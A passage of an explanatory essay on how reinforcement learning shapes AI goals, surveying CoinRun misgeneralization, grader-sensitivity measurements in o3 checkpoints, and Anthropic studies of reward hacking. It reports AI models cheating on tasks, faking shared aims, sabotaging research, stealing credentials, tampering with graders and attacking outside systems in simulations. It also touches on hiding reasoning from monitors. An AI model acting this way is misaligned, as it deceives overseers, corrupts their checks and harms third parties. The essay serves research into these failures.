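The agents in CoinRun also seem unlikely to have had a single, explicit internal objective. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned a value function as well as a policy. The value function gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value function was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent had learned a policy of going right, even though its value function favored being at the wall.

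We can infer less about language models from these results, because a game-playing agent knows nothing about rewards except what it learns in the game. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about them that can be reinforced. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what starting from a pretrained language model would change.

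Varied training may also favour this kind of goal. Moving the coin in some levels removes the connection between reward and going right. But if a language model trains on thousands of different tasks, few simple rules work in all of them, and "do whatever the grader accepts" is one that does. That rule earns as much reward as doing what the developer wants, and more if the grader makes mistakes. Turner acknowledged that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward for a similar reason.

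### Measuring the pull of the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether this happens. They used several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and papers. One copy read that the grader rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy read the reverse. If $f$ is the first style, the measure is

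$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership prefers } f)$$

where each rate is how often the copy uses that style. Suppose a model uses it 70% of the time when the grader is said to like it, and 30% when the leadership is. The gap is 40 percentage points, which means the model sides with the grader more than with the leadership. A model that cared only about the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap.

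The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. When the researchers set other parties against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gaps were smaller and changed less between versions. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

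The method also worked on models whose training the researchers knew about. The average gap on one coding style was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a second reward-hacking model, which matched other signs that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to its grader, although it comes from one training run and a few kinds of task. It doesn't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it follows the grader only to protect some other objective.

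### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to the company's summary, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to reward hack, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. As expected, it learned to cheat. At the same point in training, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage research and pretend to share its developers' aims.

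None of those behaviours was needed to cheat on a coding task. In a 2025 experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues had already seen bad behaviour spread in a similar way without reinforcement learning. They trained a model on insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some of the same researchers later found that teaching a model 19th-century names for birds made it express 19th-century opinions about women.

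The most informative result in Anthropic's study came from changing the model's instructions but not its rewards. The researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that this cut the other misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

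The model therefore learned different things from the same cheating and the same reward, depending on its instructions. A successful cheat may reinforce a general willingness to break rules if the instructions forbid cheating or don't mention it, but is consistent with following instructions if they permit it. This difference fits Turner's account well, because the reward strengthens whatever led to the action, and the instructions can change what that is. The difference is hard to explain if the reward alone determines the goal.

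Other researchers looking for the same spread have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which models learned to reward hack without becoming badly misaligned in other ways. It also describes a 2026 reproduction with open models by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found consistent reward hacking but less consistent effects on other behaviour. So learning to cheat can make a model behave worse in general, but how much worse seems to depend on the model and the training.

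Anthropic's follow-up appeared in August 2026. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. (Hubinger is one of the researchers.)

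The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, attacked computer systems in simulated tests to get the answers. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it stole credentials, searched Hugging Face for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another, it attacked an outside company's systems after saying they were real. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

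Hacker-Opus behaved well when it had no obvious grader to satisfy. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the paper also reports that Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

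The pattern is closer to pursuing reward itself than Turner had expected. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning often expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or get a high score. But training had repeatedly rewarded it for cheating, so Turner's mechanism would also strengthen its tendency to think about the grader. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a high score on the current task may have become the model's internal objective, although its behaviour alone can't show that it searches for plans to achieve that objective.

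These simulations used environments chosen for their faults, and Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking contributed to recent real incidents. In its September 2026 assessment of such incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It thinks changes to its training environments have since improved its models' reasoning. It also says its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Ordinary tests of Hacker-Opus's behaviour made it look well aligned, which shows how audits can miss such problems.

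### Would rewarding steps help?

Rewarding steps as well as results can rule out some wrong goals. In the 16/64 example, scoring the steps distinguishes a model that crosses out matching digits from one that divides by a common factor. In general, the more of a model's work the developer scores, the fewer methods are consistent with all the scores.

Rewarding intermediate steps helps only if the right and wrong goals lead to different steps in training. In CoinRun they lead to the same steps, because the coin is always on the right during training. A designer who rewards every move that brings the agent closer to the coin is therefore still rewarding it for running right. Making the bonus potential-based wouldn't help, because running right is already one of the best policies in those levels.

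A reward for steps could even make the problem worse. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a step towards the reward, without being rewarded for them, perhaps because keys offered more frequent progress than chests. A careful judge of the training games would have approved of every key the agent picked up, so a reward for steps would probably have strengthened the habit.

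With language models, the steps may reveal the goal more directly. If a model writes that it will make up an answer because the grader checks only the format, a developer who scores the reasoning can penalise that. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues similarly that adding reward models and monitors of written reasoning creates a new but still imperfect reward. These additions may make a cheat harder to find, but it would still score higher than honest work if the model found it.

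The experiments in which step scores improved mathematical reasoning don't answer the question either, because they tested models on problems much like those in training. To test what a model pursues, researchers have to change something that stayed fixed during training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

It is hard to know in advance what to change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to arrange what she prefers, or just to book restaurants. Rating each step of its bookings wouldn't have shown which goal it had learned, because before the pandemic every step was what Alice wanted. A developer would have had to think of including situations where she wanted to stay at home.

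Shah and colleagues also suggest examining the computations inside a network, so that developers can select models that produce good results for good reasons. This could in principle distinguish two models that behave identically throughout training. They caution that selecting models this way might produce one that deceives the tools used to examine it.
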